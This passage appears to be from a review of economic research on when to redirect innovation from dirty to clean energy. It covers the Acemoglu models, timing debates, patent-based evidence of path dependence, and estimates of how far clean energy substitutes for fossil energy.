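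The loss is also larger when clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. Scientists spend the delay improving dirty machines, and that work keeps some value as long as people use them. Suppose clean technology eventually becomes twice as productive as dirty, and there is no carbon tax. Ten extra years of dirty progress would then add about 6% to output if the elasticity of substitution is 3, but only 0.6% if it is 10, because few people would still be using dirty machines. A carbon tax would reduce both figures.

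Even if delay makes a switch to clean research more expensive, an early switch isn't necessarily best. With an elasticity of 3 and a discount rate of 1.5%, the best policy is to wait about 50 years before moving scientists to clean research. In the worked example, the technology gap would grow from 2.5 to 6.7 in that time, and a later switch would cost more, as the argument for early action says. The government still prefers to wait because dirty research adds over three times as much to output at the start, and the gains from clean research are too distant to count for much.

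In this case, the temperature rises for about 300 years and peaks fairly close to 6°C, the level at which disaster occurs in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues chose their damage estimates to match Nordhaus's for warming of up to 3°C, and anyone who expects more harm than that would want to switch sooner. With an elasticity of 10, the temperature in the model returns to its pre-industrial level after about 90 years. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that carbon in the atmosphere falls more slowly in reality, so emissions during a delay probably do more lasting harm than the table implies.

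### A model built from firms

A later model, from *Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), has more detail about firms and no disaster threshold. It divides the economy into many products. Producers can make each one with clean or dirty technology and use whichever is cheaper after tax. Each technology has its own quality ladder for each product, and each rung raises productivity by 6.3%. A successful innovation usually lands one rung above the best existing version of the same technology, but 4% are breakthroughs that land one rung above the best technology of either type.

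Lock-in works product by product here. If the dirty version of a product is 20 rungs ahead, it is 3.4 times as productive, and a firm that moves the clean version up one rung still sells nothing. Clean research is profitable only for products where clean technology is already close to the lead. A long run of unprofitable steps brings more products to that point, and after that clean research can support itself.

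Firms also build on their own past, because a firm's output of inventions depends on how many products it already leads in as well as how many scientists it employs. In the main version of the model, doubling either one alone raises output by 41%. That version sets the exponent on scientists at 0.5, but estimates range from 0.29 to 0.76 depending on the method. With a value of 0.35, past knowledge matters more and a research subsidy is less effective, so the best carbon tax eventually rises to 530%.

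Acemoglu and colleagues fitted the model to 1,576 firms in the US energy sector between 1975 and 2004, using census records, patents and a government survey of research spending. These firms did 19% of all industrial research in the United States. In 13% of industries, clean-energy firms had built up more patents than dirty-energy firms. For most products, dirty technology led by only a few technological steps, but for 11% it led by 20 or more.

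The chance of a breakthrough is a rougher estimate, because patent records don't show when a clean technology overtakes a dirty one. The estimate is based instead on the share of new patents that within three years were drawing more citations than 90% of the energy patents filed five to ten years earlier. That share was about 4%, and changing the figure to 3% or 5% makes little difference to the best policy.

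Without any policy, clean research in the model soon stops despite occasional breakthroughs, and the temperature rises by another 11°C in 200 years. The best policy keeps warming below 2°C. It starts with a very large research subsidy and a low carbon tax, which rises to almost 90% over 130 years and falls back to zero by about year 180.

Waiting 50 years and then following the best policy costs the equivalent of 1.7% of consumption, at a discount rate of 1%. Never using a research subsidy costs 1.9%. Acemoglu and colleagues call the cost of delay significant in their abstract and relatively modest in the body of the paper. Both descriptions are defensible, because a permanent loss of 1.7% is a lot of money but far less than the 8.5% that the 2012 model gives for a delay of only ten years. If warming is five times as damaging as assumed, the 50-year delay costs about 12.5%.

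In the main version, a government that starts late pushes less hard than one that starts on time. By then the technology gap is so large that a fast switch is no longer worth the lost consumption, and the switch takes about 300 years. The accumulated lead of dirty technology thus makes a future government less willing to act, as well as making action more expensive. At the higher level of damage, however, a late government pushes harder than one that started on time.

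In this model, a weak policy that begins today and never gets stronger can be much worse than an adequate one that begins in 50 years. The US government paid for 49% of the research at the clean firms in the sample and 11% at the dirty ones, equivalent to a 43% subsidy for clean research relative to dirty. Without a carbon tax, that subsidy is too small to redirect research, and keeping it forever leads to a loss of close to 100% of consumption. Adding a carbon tax of 23% causes a fairly quick switch and reduces the loss to 1.2%.

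### Moving research early and emissions later

In both models, early action is mostly research. With an elasticity of 3 and a discount rate of 0.1%, the best policy in the 2012 model moves every scientist to clean research immediately, yet clean inputs take over a century to reach 90% of the total. In the 2016 model, the research subsidy is largest in the first few decades, while the carbon tax peaks after 130 years. Emissions start to respond right away, but the government doesn't force most of the change until clean technology is good enough to make it cheap.

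Goulder and Mathai had already given a reason for this order in 2000. They argued that research makes only future emission cuts cheaper, so some cuts should wait. When progress comes from learning by doing instead, the effect on timing is ambiguous.

Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $100 now, and that induced progress will lower the cost to $70 later, both in today's money. If the progress comes from laboratories, it is better to wait. If it comes from installing equipment, avoiding a tonne now also makes future cuts cheaper. If it takes 4 cents off the cost of each of 1,000 later tonnes, it saves $40, so the net cost of acting now is $60 and acting now is better. If it takes off only 2 cents, the net cost is $80 and it is better to wait.

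Goulder and Mathai find a lower carbon tax for a similar reason, which is that a tonne emitted today is less of a problem if offsetting it later will be cheap. In their model, the tax is always lower when the aim is to reach a fixed concentration of carbon dioxide at the lowest cost. When the aim is to balance the cost of cuts against the harm from warming, the result also requires that each addition to the concentration does more harm than the one before.

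### When the government has only a carbon tax

The case for delaying emission cuts assumes that somebody pays for the research in the meantime. *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy* (Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl 2007; revised version published in 2009) examines what happens if the government can't arrange that. In the paper's model, inventors develop new types of equipment for carbon-free energy and sell the patents to manufacturers. A patent lasts one period, or ten years in the simulations, and then anybody can use the idea.

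A government with every policy tool it needs combines a carbon tax equal to the damage from emissions with separate policies for equipment and research, as in the 2012 model. The case for supporting the industry's research weakens as the industry matures. Research support should therefore come early, and some emission cuts can wait, much as Goulder and Mathai concluded.

When a carbon tax is the only instrument, it has to create a market for inventors as well as limit emissions, so the best tax is always higher than the damage from each tonne emitted. In the simulations it starts at about twice the damage, and the ratio falls as the industry matures. Gerlagh and colleagues favour front-loaded policy in this sense, but the tax itself can still rise over time because the damage from each tonne grows.

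They also prove that in this situation it makes no difference whether progress comes from research or from learning by doing. For any version of the research model with a carbon tax alone, there is a version of the learning model with the same best tax and the same emission cuts. This is because patents last only ten years. Inventors have to earn their money back in that time, so nobody develops a technology unless customers will buy it soon. Technology then improves only if people use it, which is what learning by doing assumes.

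The disagreement with Goulder and Mathai is therefore mostly about what the government can do and how long patents last, and partly about what each side compares. Goulder and Mathai compare a world that has induced progress with one that doesn't. Gerlagh and colleagues, following a criticism by Pade and Greaker, object that the world with induced progress simply has cheaper technology in the future, which would favour later cuts wherever it came from. They compare the tax with the damage at each date instead. Both findings can be true of the same policy, since induced progress may lower the best tax and still leave it starting above the damage.

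Real governments fall between the two cases. They can pay for clean research directly, and MIT News reported that the US federal budget for 2016 included about $6.4 billion for it. But the 2016 model suggests that US support was too weak to redirect research by itself. If a government can't or won't spend enough on research, it has a better reason to start emission cuts early.

This choice affects emissions much less than having a climate policy at all. Gerlagh and colleagues ran a version in which the government can use every instrument but allows the same total climate damage as under the tax alone. Carbon-free energy starts slightly lower than under the tax alone and catches up around 2040. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air peaks around 2100 in every version with a policy, but keeps rising without one.

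### Whether inventors believe the policy will last

A temporary subsidy is enough in the standard model only if it lasts until clean research can attract scientists without it. Suppose a new government in the worked example ends the subsidy after 20 years. By then the technology gap has fallen from 2.5 to 1.7, but clean research still earns only half as much as dirty research, so every scientist returns to dirty research. After another 20 years the gap is 2.5 again. Both technologies are better than they were at the start, but the next attempt at a switch will need another 47 years.

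The commitment is shorter when the inputs are closer substitutes. With an elasticity of 10 and a gap of 1.32, it is about 18 years, which is still longer than most governments last. By then clean technology is about 8% ahead, enough that scientists won't all return to dirty research together.

In the 2012 model, patents expire after five years, so scientists consider only the current subsidy and don't have to trust promises about future policy. Real inventors usually have to look further ahead. Suppose a project costs $100 now and earns $20 a year from year 6 to year 15, but only while a climate policy remains in force. If the policy is certain to survive, the project earns $200. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government repeals it for good, the expected income is $118, and the project is barely worth doing. At 10% a year, the expected income falls to $69, and a sensible firm would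 drop the project, even if the policy later turned out to last all fifteen years.

Greaker and Heggedal find that, with longer patents and a high elasticity, the expectation of a rising carbon tax can redirect research by itself. This finding is weaker if inventors doubt that the tax will rise, and they have some reason to. A government may set a high future tax partly to attract research, and it no longer has that reason once the research exists. In the 2016 model, a government that uses only a carbon tax raises it above 300%. A later government that already had good clean technology would be tempted to cut it.

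Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the government commits at the start to the whole sequence of taxes and subsidies. They note that it may later want to depart from the plan, and they list this problem as a major next step for research. Goulder reports that models in which policy induces technical progress give lower cost estimates, especially when governments announce the policy in advance. That benefit presumably depends on firms believing the announcement.

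Firms need less trust in the government to act on a research grant than on a promised carbon tax. In the 2012 model, it makes no difference whether the subsidy covers part of the cost of research or adds to the profit afterwards. In practice, a firm that has received a grant keeps it if the government changes, while a firm that has relied on a future carbon tax may lose everything. This is another reason to fund research first, although a grant can't guarantee a market for the result.

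Markets for low-carbon technology have shrunk before. Dugoua and Moscona cite the worldwide fall in nuclear energy investment during the 1990s, after the Chernobyl accident, as one of several reversals in the direction of technology. A firm deciding whether to start fifteen years of clean research has to consider the chance of another reversal.

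## Evidence that firms and countries innovate where they innovated before

The case for early action assumes that a company with many engine patents will invent more engines partly because it has those patents. Carmakers are a good test of this because many of them work on both engines and electric vehicles, and they sell in countries with very different fuel prices. Researchers can therefore compare the influence of past work with that of current prices. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) made this comparison using patents from around the world in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*.

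### The car industry study

Aghion and colleagues sorted car patents using the technology codes that patent offices assign to every patent. Clean patents cover electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, while dirty patents cover the internal combustion engine and its parts. They use "grey" for dirty patents on technologies that reduce an engine's fuel use, such as electronically controlled fuel injection. They count grey patents as dirty in their main results and separate them in a further set of results.

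Most patents are worth very little, so the study counts only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. That leaves 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions between 1978 and 2005. The statistical analysis covers 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. On average, each produced a clean invention about every twelve years and a dirty one every four or five.

The study assigns each firm its own fuel price, a weighted average of prices including tax in 25 countries. A country's weight depends on how many of the firm's patents were filed there between 1965 and 1985, because companies pay for protection where they expect to sell. If a firm had 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, US prices count for two-thirds and German prices for one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Nothing the firm invents after 1985 can change the weights.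 The analysis also removes anything that affects all firms in the same year, such as the world oil price. Most of the remaining price differences come from national fuel taxes.

A firm's own knowledge stock is the sum of its past patents, shrunk by 20% each year, so ten clean patents count as about five after three years. Aghion and colleagues measured what the firm might learn from nearby inventors by adding up the stocks of all other firms in each country, then weighting each country's total by the share of the firm's own inventors who worked there between 1965 and 1985. For example, work at Toyota's US laboratories adds to the US total for other firms, and the US total counts for Toyota according to the share of its inventors there.

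Leaving out some controls, the equation for clean patents is

Clean patents = F × (fuel price)^a × (own clean stock)^b × (own dirty stock)^c × (local clean stock)^d × (local dirty stock)^e

where F is a constant for each firm and everything else on the right comes from the year before. The exponents are elasticities, so if b is 0.3, a firm with a 10% larger clean stock files about 3% more clean patents. A matching equation covers dirty patents. These are the main estimates:

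| | Effect on clean patents | Effect on dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Own clean stock | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Own dirty stock | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Local clean stock | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Local dirty stock | −0.17 | 0.15 |

Firms seem to stay in their field, though experience with engines helps clean research a little. Aghion and colleagues find that a firm with twice the stock of dirty patents files 47% more dirty patents but only 10% more clean ones. Having twice the stock of clean patents goes with 24% more clean patents and no more dirty ones. When they separate out the grey patents, which cover fuel efficiency, the benefit to clean research comes from those patents and not from other engine research.

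A 10% higher fuel price also goes with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones, although the margin of error for clean patents is wide (an elasticity of roughly 0.2 to 1.7). Higher electricity prices reduce clean patenting. That would be hard to explain if the fuel price were only a sign of growing concern about the climate, because such concern should go with higher prices for both fuel and electricity.

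Public research subsidies had no measurable effect on clean patents, which is a difficulty for a theory that relies on such subsidies. They were associated with more grey patents, and Aghion and colleagues note that most of the money was for energy efficiency.

### Is it past work or lasting skill?

A firm with a lasting skill in one field looks path dependent even if its past work contributes nothing to its present work. Suppose one carmaker has brilliant engine designers and files ten engine patents every year, while another has mediocre designers and files one. The first firm's past patents predict its future patents perfectly, yet it might still file ten next year if it lost all its old patents and everything it learned from them.

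One remedy is to compare each firm with its own average, so that only its ups and downs count, but this biases the estimates when past patents are part of the explanation. A lucky year in 1990 raises both the firm's patent stock in 1991 and the average against which 1991 is measured. Aghion and colleagues tried a standard method of this kind and got an elasticity of 0.43 for clean patents with respect to the firm's own clean stock, and 0.65 for dirty patents with respect to its own dirty stock. They distrust the method, partly because it implies that a 10% rise in fuel prices cuts dirty patenting by about a quarter.

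A firm's lasting skill can also be measured by what it patented before 1986. This gives much higher elasticities, 0.88 for clean and 1.07 for dirty. But hardly anyone filed clean patents before 1986, so we can learn little from them about who was good at clean research. Aghion and colleagues suspect that these figures still include some lasting differences between firms. Their preferred method instead estimates each firm's usual level from later years, which gives the 0.31 and 0.56 in the table.

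All three methods find path dependence, but their estimates differ on whether a lead grows or fades. Suppose every carmaker's dirty stock doubled while clean stocks stayed the same. On the preferred estimates, carmakers' own knowledge and local knowledge would together raise dirty patenting by 63% and barely change clean patenting. Dirty patenting would have to double to keep the stock at its new level, so the extra lead would slowly shrink. The result resembles lock-in only on the estimates that use patents from before 1986, where dirty patenting would rise by 141% and clean patenting would fall by 12%, so the lead would grow.

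That comparison is rough because a patent stock isn't the same as productivity. In the standard model, the technology gap can keep widening while the ratio of dirty to clean patents falls, as long as scientists produce more dirty inventions than clean ones each year.

Even the preferred method removes only differences between firms that stay constant. If a firm starts a ten-year fuel cell programme in 1995, it will probably file clean patents in both 1996 and 1999, because the same people are working through the same plan. The analysis would wrongly attribute some of the 1999 patents to those of 1996. Firms don't control national fuel taxes, which helps isolate the effect of prices, but nothing comparable changes a firm's past patents from outside. The estimated effect of past patents is therefore less certain than that of prices, and may well be too high.

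The evidence about countries is weaker still. Firms in the same country share universities, regulators and government contracts, which could push them all in the same direction even if they learn nothing from each other. In one check, Aghion and colleagues studied the difference between each firm's clean and dirty patenting, controlling for everything that affects all firms in a country in a given year. A firm's own past patents still mattered, but the patents of nearby inventors had no clear effect.

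### How high a carbon tax

Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to project when the world's stock of clean patents would overtake its stock of dirty ones. If fuel prices stay at their 2005 level, this happens well after 2030. A permanent 10% price rise in 2006 brings the date forward, but it is still after 2030. It takes a 40% rise to bring it forward to 2020. For petrol at $1 a litre, that would mean a tax of about $175 a tonne of carbon dioxide, since burning a litre releases roughly 2.3 kilograms. If the tax also slowed yearly economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point, the date would be 2022.

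Another run held the influence of past patents at its 2005 level. Without a tax, the gap between clean and dirty stocks was narrower, but the tax did less to close it. This matches the standard model, in which path dependence first obstructs a switch and later reinforces it.

The projection with unchanged prices is less alarming than the standard model because clean patenting eventually catches up, helped by earlier rises in fuel prices and by growing incomes, which favour clean research in these estimates. In the actual data, annual clean patents rose from 10% of dirty patents in the 1980s to 60% in 2005. Aghion and colleagues describe the projections as a rough exploration, and their data end before the fall in US clean innovation during the 2010s that Dugoua and Moscona mention.

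### Electricity firms

An industry can shift from one technology to another even if none of its firms do. In *Directing Technical Change from Fossil-Fuel to Renewable Energy Innovation*, Noailly and Smeets (2013; final version 2015) studied 31,377 patents for electricity generation by 5,261 European firms between 1978 and 2006. They calculated fuel prices for each firm much as the car study did. About 70% of the firms patented only fossil technology, 25% patented only renewable technology, and the remaining 280 firms patented both. These mixed firms were older and much larger on average, and they held about a third of the patents.

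The number of renewable patents began to catch up with fossil patents in the 1990s, mainly because new specialised firms entered renewable research while fossil specialists dropped out. Mixed firms filed fewer fossil patents but only slightly more renewable ones. Fuel prices and market size influenced which specialised firms entered. For mixed firms, the main influence was their own past patents. Noailly and Smeets conclude that research support aimed at these firms would probably redirect them better than a general rise in energy prices would.

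Noailly and Smeets study the two groups separately, so they avoid comparing a large company that patents constantly with a small one that has a single idea. Separating the groups doesn't by itself account for lasting differences between firms in the same group. Each firm's label also depends on what it did over the whole period. A fossil specialist that moved into renewables would count as a mixed firm, so the specialists are by definition firms that never switched.

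Their finding still matters for the argument about delay. If large companies are stuck in their existing technologies but newcomers are not, the cost of redirecting research depends on how easily new firms can start. The standard model leaves this out, because scientists in it can change fields at the start of each period.

Baum, Lööf and colleagues (2026) studied solar power in *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies*, a working paper from the Swedish Agency for Growth Policy Analysis. Their data cover about 7,000 patents by some 2,100 firms in 12 European countries, and the main analysis runs from 1990 to 2015. Each extra solar patent in a firm's stock is associated with 17% more solar patents a year by one method and about 10% more by another. The firm's wind and fossil patents make little or no difference to its solar patenting.

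There are several reasons for caution about this apparently strong support. Baum and colleagues control for lasting differences in skill by using what each firm patented in the 1980s, and that type of control gave the highest estimates in the car study. They also try methods that allow for other constant differences between firms. But they lag most of their explanatory variables by a year and not the patent stock. If the stock includes the current year's patents, part of the result is true by construction. The summary statistics also seem to contain an error, because the figures for public investment in solar power are identical to those for solar patents, including the maximum of 20. Baum and colleagues themselves say that their estimates are associations and not proof of cause.

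### A field can run short of ideas

Past research can also make new research harder, because inventors find the easier ideas first. Popp looked for this effect in US energy patents from 1970 to 1994 in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, a 1999 working paper published as an article in 2002. He sorted the patents into 22 groups, half about supplying energy, such as solar power, and half about using it, such as recovering waste heat from factories.

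Energy patents rose steeply during the oil crises of the 1970s, but in most technology groups they peaked late in the decade, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. If research had remained equally productive, inventors should have stayed interested until prices fell. Popp used patents' citations to earlier patents to measure how useful existing knowledge was. If later inventors seldom cite a given year's patents, allowing for other influences on citation, those patents probably gave them little to build on. The results pointed to diminishing returns over time. Popp found that high energy prices and useful existing knowledge both led to more patents, and that leaving out the quality of knowledge distorts the estimates.

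Popp compared each field with itself over time, so it doesn't matter if one field always produces more patents than another. But the study has no data on individual firms, and Aghion and colleagues worry that the effect it attributes to energy prices could partly reflect other economic events that moved both energy prices and invention.

The price effect was also much smaller than in the car study. According to Aghion and colleagues, Popp's published article found a short-run elasticity of 0.06, and a later study by Crabb and Johnson that applied the same approach to US cars found about 0.4. Both studies counted fuel efficiency as clean technology. When Aghion and colleagues do the same, their estimate falls to between 0.4 and 0.6.

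Popp's diminishing returns are compatible with the path dependence in the car study. A firm with a large stock can do better than its rivals in any given year even if the whole field is getting harder. The car study wouldn't detect a general decline, because it controls for whatever affects all firms in the same year. This limitation is important for the timing argument. If good ideas were running out for engines but not for batteries, the technology gap would widen more slowly than the standard model assumes, and delay would cost less.

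### Inventors and the places they grew up

Knowledge also resides in people, who may keep to one direction for a whole career. In *Inventing Green*, Mehic (2026) studies this using the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, after which rain brought radioactive fallout down on some parts of Sweden and largely spared others. Where it rained that week was unrelated to local industry, so Mehic could compare 284 municipalities almost as if the fallout had been assigned at random.

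For about twenty years there was no clear difference. From 2007 onwards, municipalities with one standard deviation more fallout produced about 12% more green patents per person, but no more patents overall. (The percentage is approximate where counts are small, because the calculation adds one to every patent count to include places with none.) Mehic linked a sample of 1,149 patents to population records and found that the effect came from inventors who were under 20 at the time of the accident. Their first patents were also more likely to be green, so they seem to have started in green technology rather than switching to it later.

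The fallout gave people no technical knowledge, but it presumably left them with a lasting interest in green technology. Surveys support this, since people who lived in affected areas as children were more favourable to green technology as adults, while general concern about the environment rose no faster there than elsewhere. Mehic's study has the outside source of variation that the studies of firms lack, but the variation is in people's experience rather than in the stock of earlier research. It also makes those studies harder to interpret, because a company that happened to employ many inventors exposed to the fallout as children would file green patents year after year, and its earlier patents would appear to be the reason.

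The effect is modest. Mehic's estimates imply about 250 extra green patents among the 8,144 that Swedes filed from 2007 to 2021. Still, a two-decade delay between an experience and its effect on invention suggests that a government can't quickly make up for a shortage of people who want to do clean research.

Inventors' past work may matter even when energy prices change. According to Mehic, Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) found that most of the response to higher energy prices came from inventors already working on clean technology, and little came from newcomers. Noailly and Smeets found that new firms were responsible for the rise in renewable patents. Both findings can be true if experienced inventors start or join the new firms.

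### What patent counts miss

Patent counts miss the many inventions that companies keep secret, and how often companies do this varies between industries and over time. Carmakers rely on patents more than most, which is one reason Aghion and colleagues chose to study them. Popp dealt with changes over time by measuring energy patents as a share of all successful US applications, because the total fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to 32,000 in 1985 and then rose to 59,000 in 1990. Neither choice corrects for a company that sets up a patent department and files more of its ideas from then on. Its patent count will stay high for years even if it invents no more than before.

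No way of excluding worthless patents is ideal, either. Aghion and colleagues count only inventions patented on three continents, so they miss those that firms protect mainly at home. General Motors, for example, ranks third for clean car patents at the US patent office but isn't in the top ten at the European one. Noailly and Smeets included patents from national offices because small firms often can't afford to file more widely, and a stricter rule would have favoured the large firms that do mostly fossil research.

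The biggest limitation is that patent counts don't show why a firm stays in its field. Researchers would need to know how much each firm spends on clean and on dirty research to test directly whether the same effort achieves more in an already advanced field, and companies rarely publish such figures. In the theoretical model Aghion and colleagues use to explain their results, a carmaker with good engines keeps improving them because it sells many cars, even though each improvement is worth less when the engine is already good. A ban on new petrol cars would remove that incentive at once, but it wouldn't change what the firm's engineers know how to do.

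## How far clean energy can replace fossil energy

The argument for early action assumes that clean and dirty energy are close substitutes. If drivers won't take electric cars in place of petrol ones, a carmaker will put little research into electric cars even if it knows how to build good ones. In the standard model, lock-in occurs only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, and a temporary research subsidy is enough only at about 1.5 or more. Acemoglu and colleagues used elasticities of 3 and 10, and defended them by reasoning rather than measurement.

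### What happens when fossil power costs 10% more

Suppose a power company has 40 plants of equal size, 32 fossil and 8 clean, and fossil power becomes 10% more expensive relative to clean power. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of clean to fossil power rises by only 5%, which doesn't justify even one more clean plant. With an elasticity of 3, the ratio rises by a third, and the company wants 10 clean plants. With an elasticity of 10, it rises to 2.6 times its old value, and the company wants about 16.

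A household with one car can't switch partially to electric, so for households the elasticity describes how many choose each kind of car. If 2,000 of 10,000 households drive electric cars, the same price change eventually raises that number to about 2,080, 2,500 or 3,900, depending on the elasticity.

The elasticity describes how far the company eventually switches, so an estimate made too early will be too low. Suppose the company's elasticity is really 10, but only one of its fossil plants wears out each year and is replaced by a clean one. After a year it has 9 clean plants and 31 fossil ones, and an economist who compared the two years would calculate an elasticity of 1.6. After eight years it has 16 and 24, and the same calculation gives about 10. Much of the disagreement about the elasticity comes from this difference between short-run and long-run responses.

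### A critique of the 2012 model

In *The environment and directed technical change: comment*, Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011) programmed the 2012 model themselves and converted its carbon taxes into dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, figures the original paper doesn't report.

| Elasticity and discount rate | Year 5 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1.5% | $10 | $9 | $6 | $0 | $0 |
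| 3 and 0.1% | $47 | $48 | $52 | $74 | $110 |
| 3 and 1.5% | $75 | $160 | $400 | $610 | $1,100 |

The bottom row is the worst case for the claim that research subsidies let a government avoid heavy carbon taxes. After 50 years the tax takes in 23% of the economy's output, and the policy still fails to prevent catastrophic warming.

In the top row, growth falls from 2% a year to about 0.5% in the first decade and takes forty years to recover. Hourcade and colleagues call this slowdown politically unacceptable. Acemoglu and colleagues had said that policy need not sacrifice much long-run growth, and the growth rate does return to 2%, but the lost output is never made up. Clean technology in this run starts out 24% less productive than dirty technology, so output ends up about 24% below what continued fossil research would have produced, before counting any harm from warming.

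Hourcade and colleagues think both elasticities are too high and 0.5 is more plausible. At that value, the carbon tax starts at $350 and reaches $1,000 within thirty years, and the model economy can't control warming without giving up growth. They point out that much energy equipment lasts more than 50 years, and that neither coal nor gas can easily replace the liquid fuel in an engine. With an elasticity of 10, a 1% rise in the relative price of fossil fuels should cut their relative use by about 10% within five years, and they know of no case where this has happened.

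They also compare the model with studies of petrol. An elasticity of substitution of 3 implies that a 1% rise in the price of dirty energy cuts purchases of it by 1.5%, and an elasticity of 10 implies a cut of 2.4%. Surveys of the petrol studies put the cut between 0.3% and 0.6%, which fits an elasticity of substitution below 1. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the surveys date from 1998 and 2004, when hardly anyone could buy an electric car. They mostly measured changes in how far people drove and how efficient a petrol car they bought.

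If the elasticity were 0.5, research would favour clean energy without any subsidy, yet most of it has gone to fossil energy. Hourcade and colleagues notice this and treat it as a puzzle about the model, but it may equally be a reason to doubt that the elasticity is so low.

### Carbon that lingers and scientists who cost nothing

Two other objections from Hourcade and colleagues are unrelated to substitution. In the 2012 model, nature removes carbon so fast that 1.5°C of warming disappears within eighty years of the end of emissions. They put the lifetime of carbon dioxide in the model at about 50 years, whereas physical evidence suggests that some of it stays in the atmosphere for more than 10,000. They also doubt that forests and oceans would keep absorbing carbon up to 6°C of warming. When they move the disaster threshold to 4°C, the carbon tax starts at about $40 with an elasticity of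 substitution of 10 and at about $200 with an elasticity of 3.

They then changed the removal rule so that a quarter of all emissions stays in the air forever. With this change, the carbon tax never falls to zero, even when the elasticity is 10. This seems a sound correction to the claim that all climate policy can be temporary. It doesn't show that the research subsidy has to be permanent, because once clean technology has taken the lead, it still attracts scientists by itself.

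Hourcade and colleagues' remaining objection is that the model has a fixed number of scientists, who cost nothing beyond what they consume. When Hourcade and colleagues let people choose between research and production, the results were absurd. For 2% growth to be the best rate, 37% of the population would have to do research. If instead 2% growth requires only 10% of the population to do research, the best policy raises that share to 47%, and the economy grows by 8.2% a year.

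These figures are about how much research a society should do, which hardly affects the ratio of profits that steers scientists between clean and dirty work. But the fixed number of scientists does affect how much growth is lost by switching. As Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note, every scientist who starts clean research has to leave dirty research, which reduces growth. If a government could train more scientists, less growth would be lost. So the forty years of slow growth depend partly on the assumption that the number of scientists is fixed, which Hourcade and colleagues reject.

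The critics do agree with Acemoglu and colleagues that a carbon tax and a research subsidy together are better than a tax alone. The 2014 published version of their critique, *Modelling the redirection of technical change*, blames the pessimistic results on describing the whole energy system with two goods and recommends more detailed models.

### What later studies measured

When Hourcade and colleagues wrote, almost nobody had directly estimated the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017) did so in *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, using data from up to 26 countries between 1995 and 2009. Because regulation distorts energy prices, they relied instead on how output varied with the mix of inputs. They estimated an elasticity of about 2 for electricity generation and close to 3 for other industries.

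Neither figure is secure. Both rest on the assumption that technical progress improved all inputs equally, although the theory is about progress that favours one of them. The estimate of 3 for industries outside the energy sector also counts all electricity as clean, even if it came from coal, so it partly measures how easily a factory can replace a gas boiler with an electric one. Wiskich (2023), in *Perfect So Far?*, tried to reproduce the electricity result and found that it depends on an inconsistency between the original paper and its regressions.

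In *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy with Directed Technical Change*, Jo (2021) estimated the elasticity of substitution using records from 12,864 French manufacturing firms between 1995 and 2015. The paper counts electricity as clean, which is more reasonable in France than in most countries because nuclear and renewable plants generate over 90% of French electricity. Jo mainly compared different firms, because firms that have long paid different prices have had time to choose different equipment. Firms that use a lot of energy often get a discount, which could bias this comparison, so Jo predicted each firm's prices from the price it paid before the study period and the national trend. The estimated elasticities range from about 2 to 5. Following the same firms over time gives smaller values, as expected if firms need time to change their equipment.

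Jo also tested the theory's prediction that, when inputs are substitutes, technical progress favours the cheaper and more widely used one. Dirty energy cost less than a third as much as clean energy in 1995, and firms became about 2% a year better at using it over the period, while their efficiency with clean energy seemed to fall by about as much. After 2004, as the price gap narrowed and public support for clean research rose, the trend turned slightly in favour of clean energy. Jo infers these trends from energy use and prices rather than from inventions. A 2% annual fall in efficiency for two decades is hard to take literally. The published version, *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy with Biased Technical Change* (2025), still mainly finds that progress largely favoured dirty energy, with a recent shift towards clean.

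The elasticity may also change over time. *Firm Heterogeneity, Industry Dynamics and Climate Policy* (Jo and Karydas, 2024) uses the same French data to estimate it for each year, and finds that it rose from just above 2 in 1995 to over 5 in 2015. Firms that already used relatively little fossil energy could switch most easily. Jo and Karydas suggest that rising fossil prices drive the least flexible firms out of business. In their model, their exit raises the average elasticity by 10% and cuts the carbon tax needed for carbon neutrality by 48%.

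### Electricity from wind and sunshine

Substitution should be easiest in electricity, because a kettle works equally well on coal power and wind power. But wind farms produce little on a still evening, so power companies have to keep some fossil plants that run only part of the time.

Wiskich measured how far wind and solar replace fossil power, using data from 2000 to 2020 and leaving out countries that rely heavily on hydropower, nuclear power or trade with their neighbours. In the main estimate, a unit of wind or solar electricity replaces 0.57 units of fossil capacity. For instance, a company that sells 1,000 units of fossil electricity and adds 100 units from wind can close plants that used to supply 57. The remaining plants used to supply 943 units but now only need to supply 900, so they run about 5% less.

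That exchange rate showed little sign of getting worse as countries built more wind and solar. Economists call goods perfect substitutes when the exchange rate between them stays constant, so the estimated elasticity is extremely high or infinite. Wiskich thinks that the method probably overstates the elasticity, partly because companies are slow to close old plants, and that studies based on prices tend to understate it. The data also cover only cases where wind and solar supplied less than half of the electricity.

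As clean energy grows, each added unit should eventually replace less fossil energy. The first solar panels in a region save gas at noon, but once noon demand is covered, another panel saves much less. Wiskich (2019), in *Decreasing substitutability between clean and dirty energy*, showed with a simple model that the long-run elasticity falls as the clean share rises. One formula that Wiskich later fitted to the data sets the elasticity at 1 plus a constant times the ratio of fossil to clean power. If the constant were 2, the elasticity would be 19 when clean power is a tenth of the total, 3 when it is half, and 1.2 when it is nine-tenths.

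Stöckl and Zerrahn (2023), in *Substituting Clean for Dirty Energy*, used a detailed model of power supply to study shares of clean energy higher than any country has reached. They also found that substitution gets harder, though the elasticity stays above 1 if some energy storage is available. Gentile (2023), in *Relying on Intermittency*, adds that the market provides too little storage without government support.

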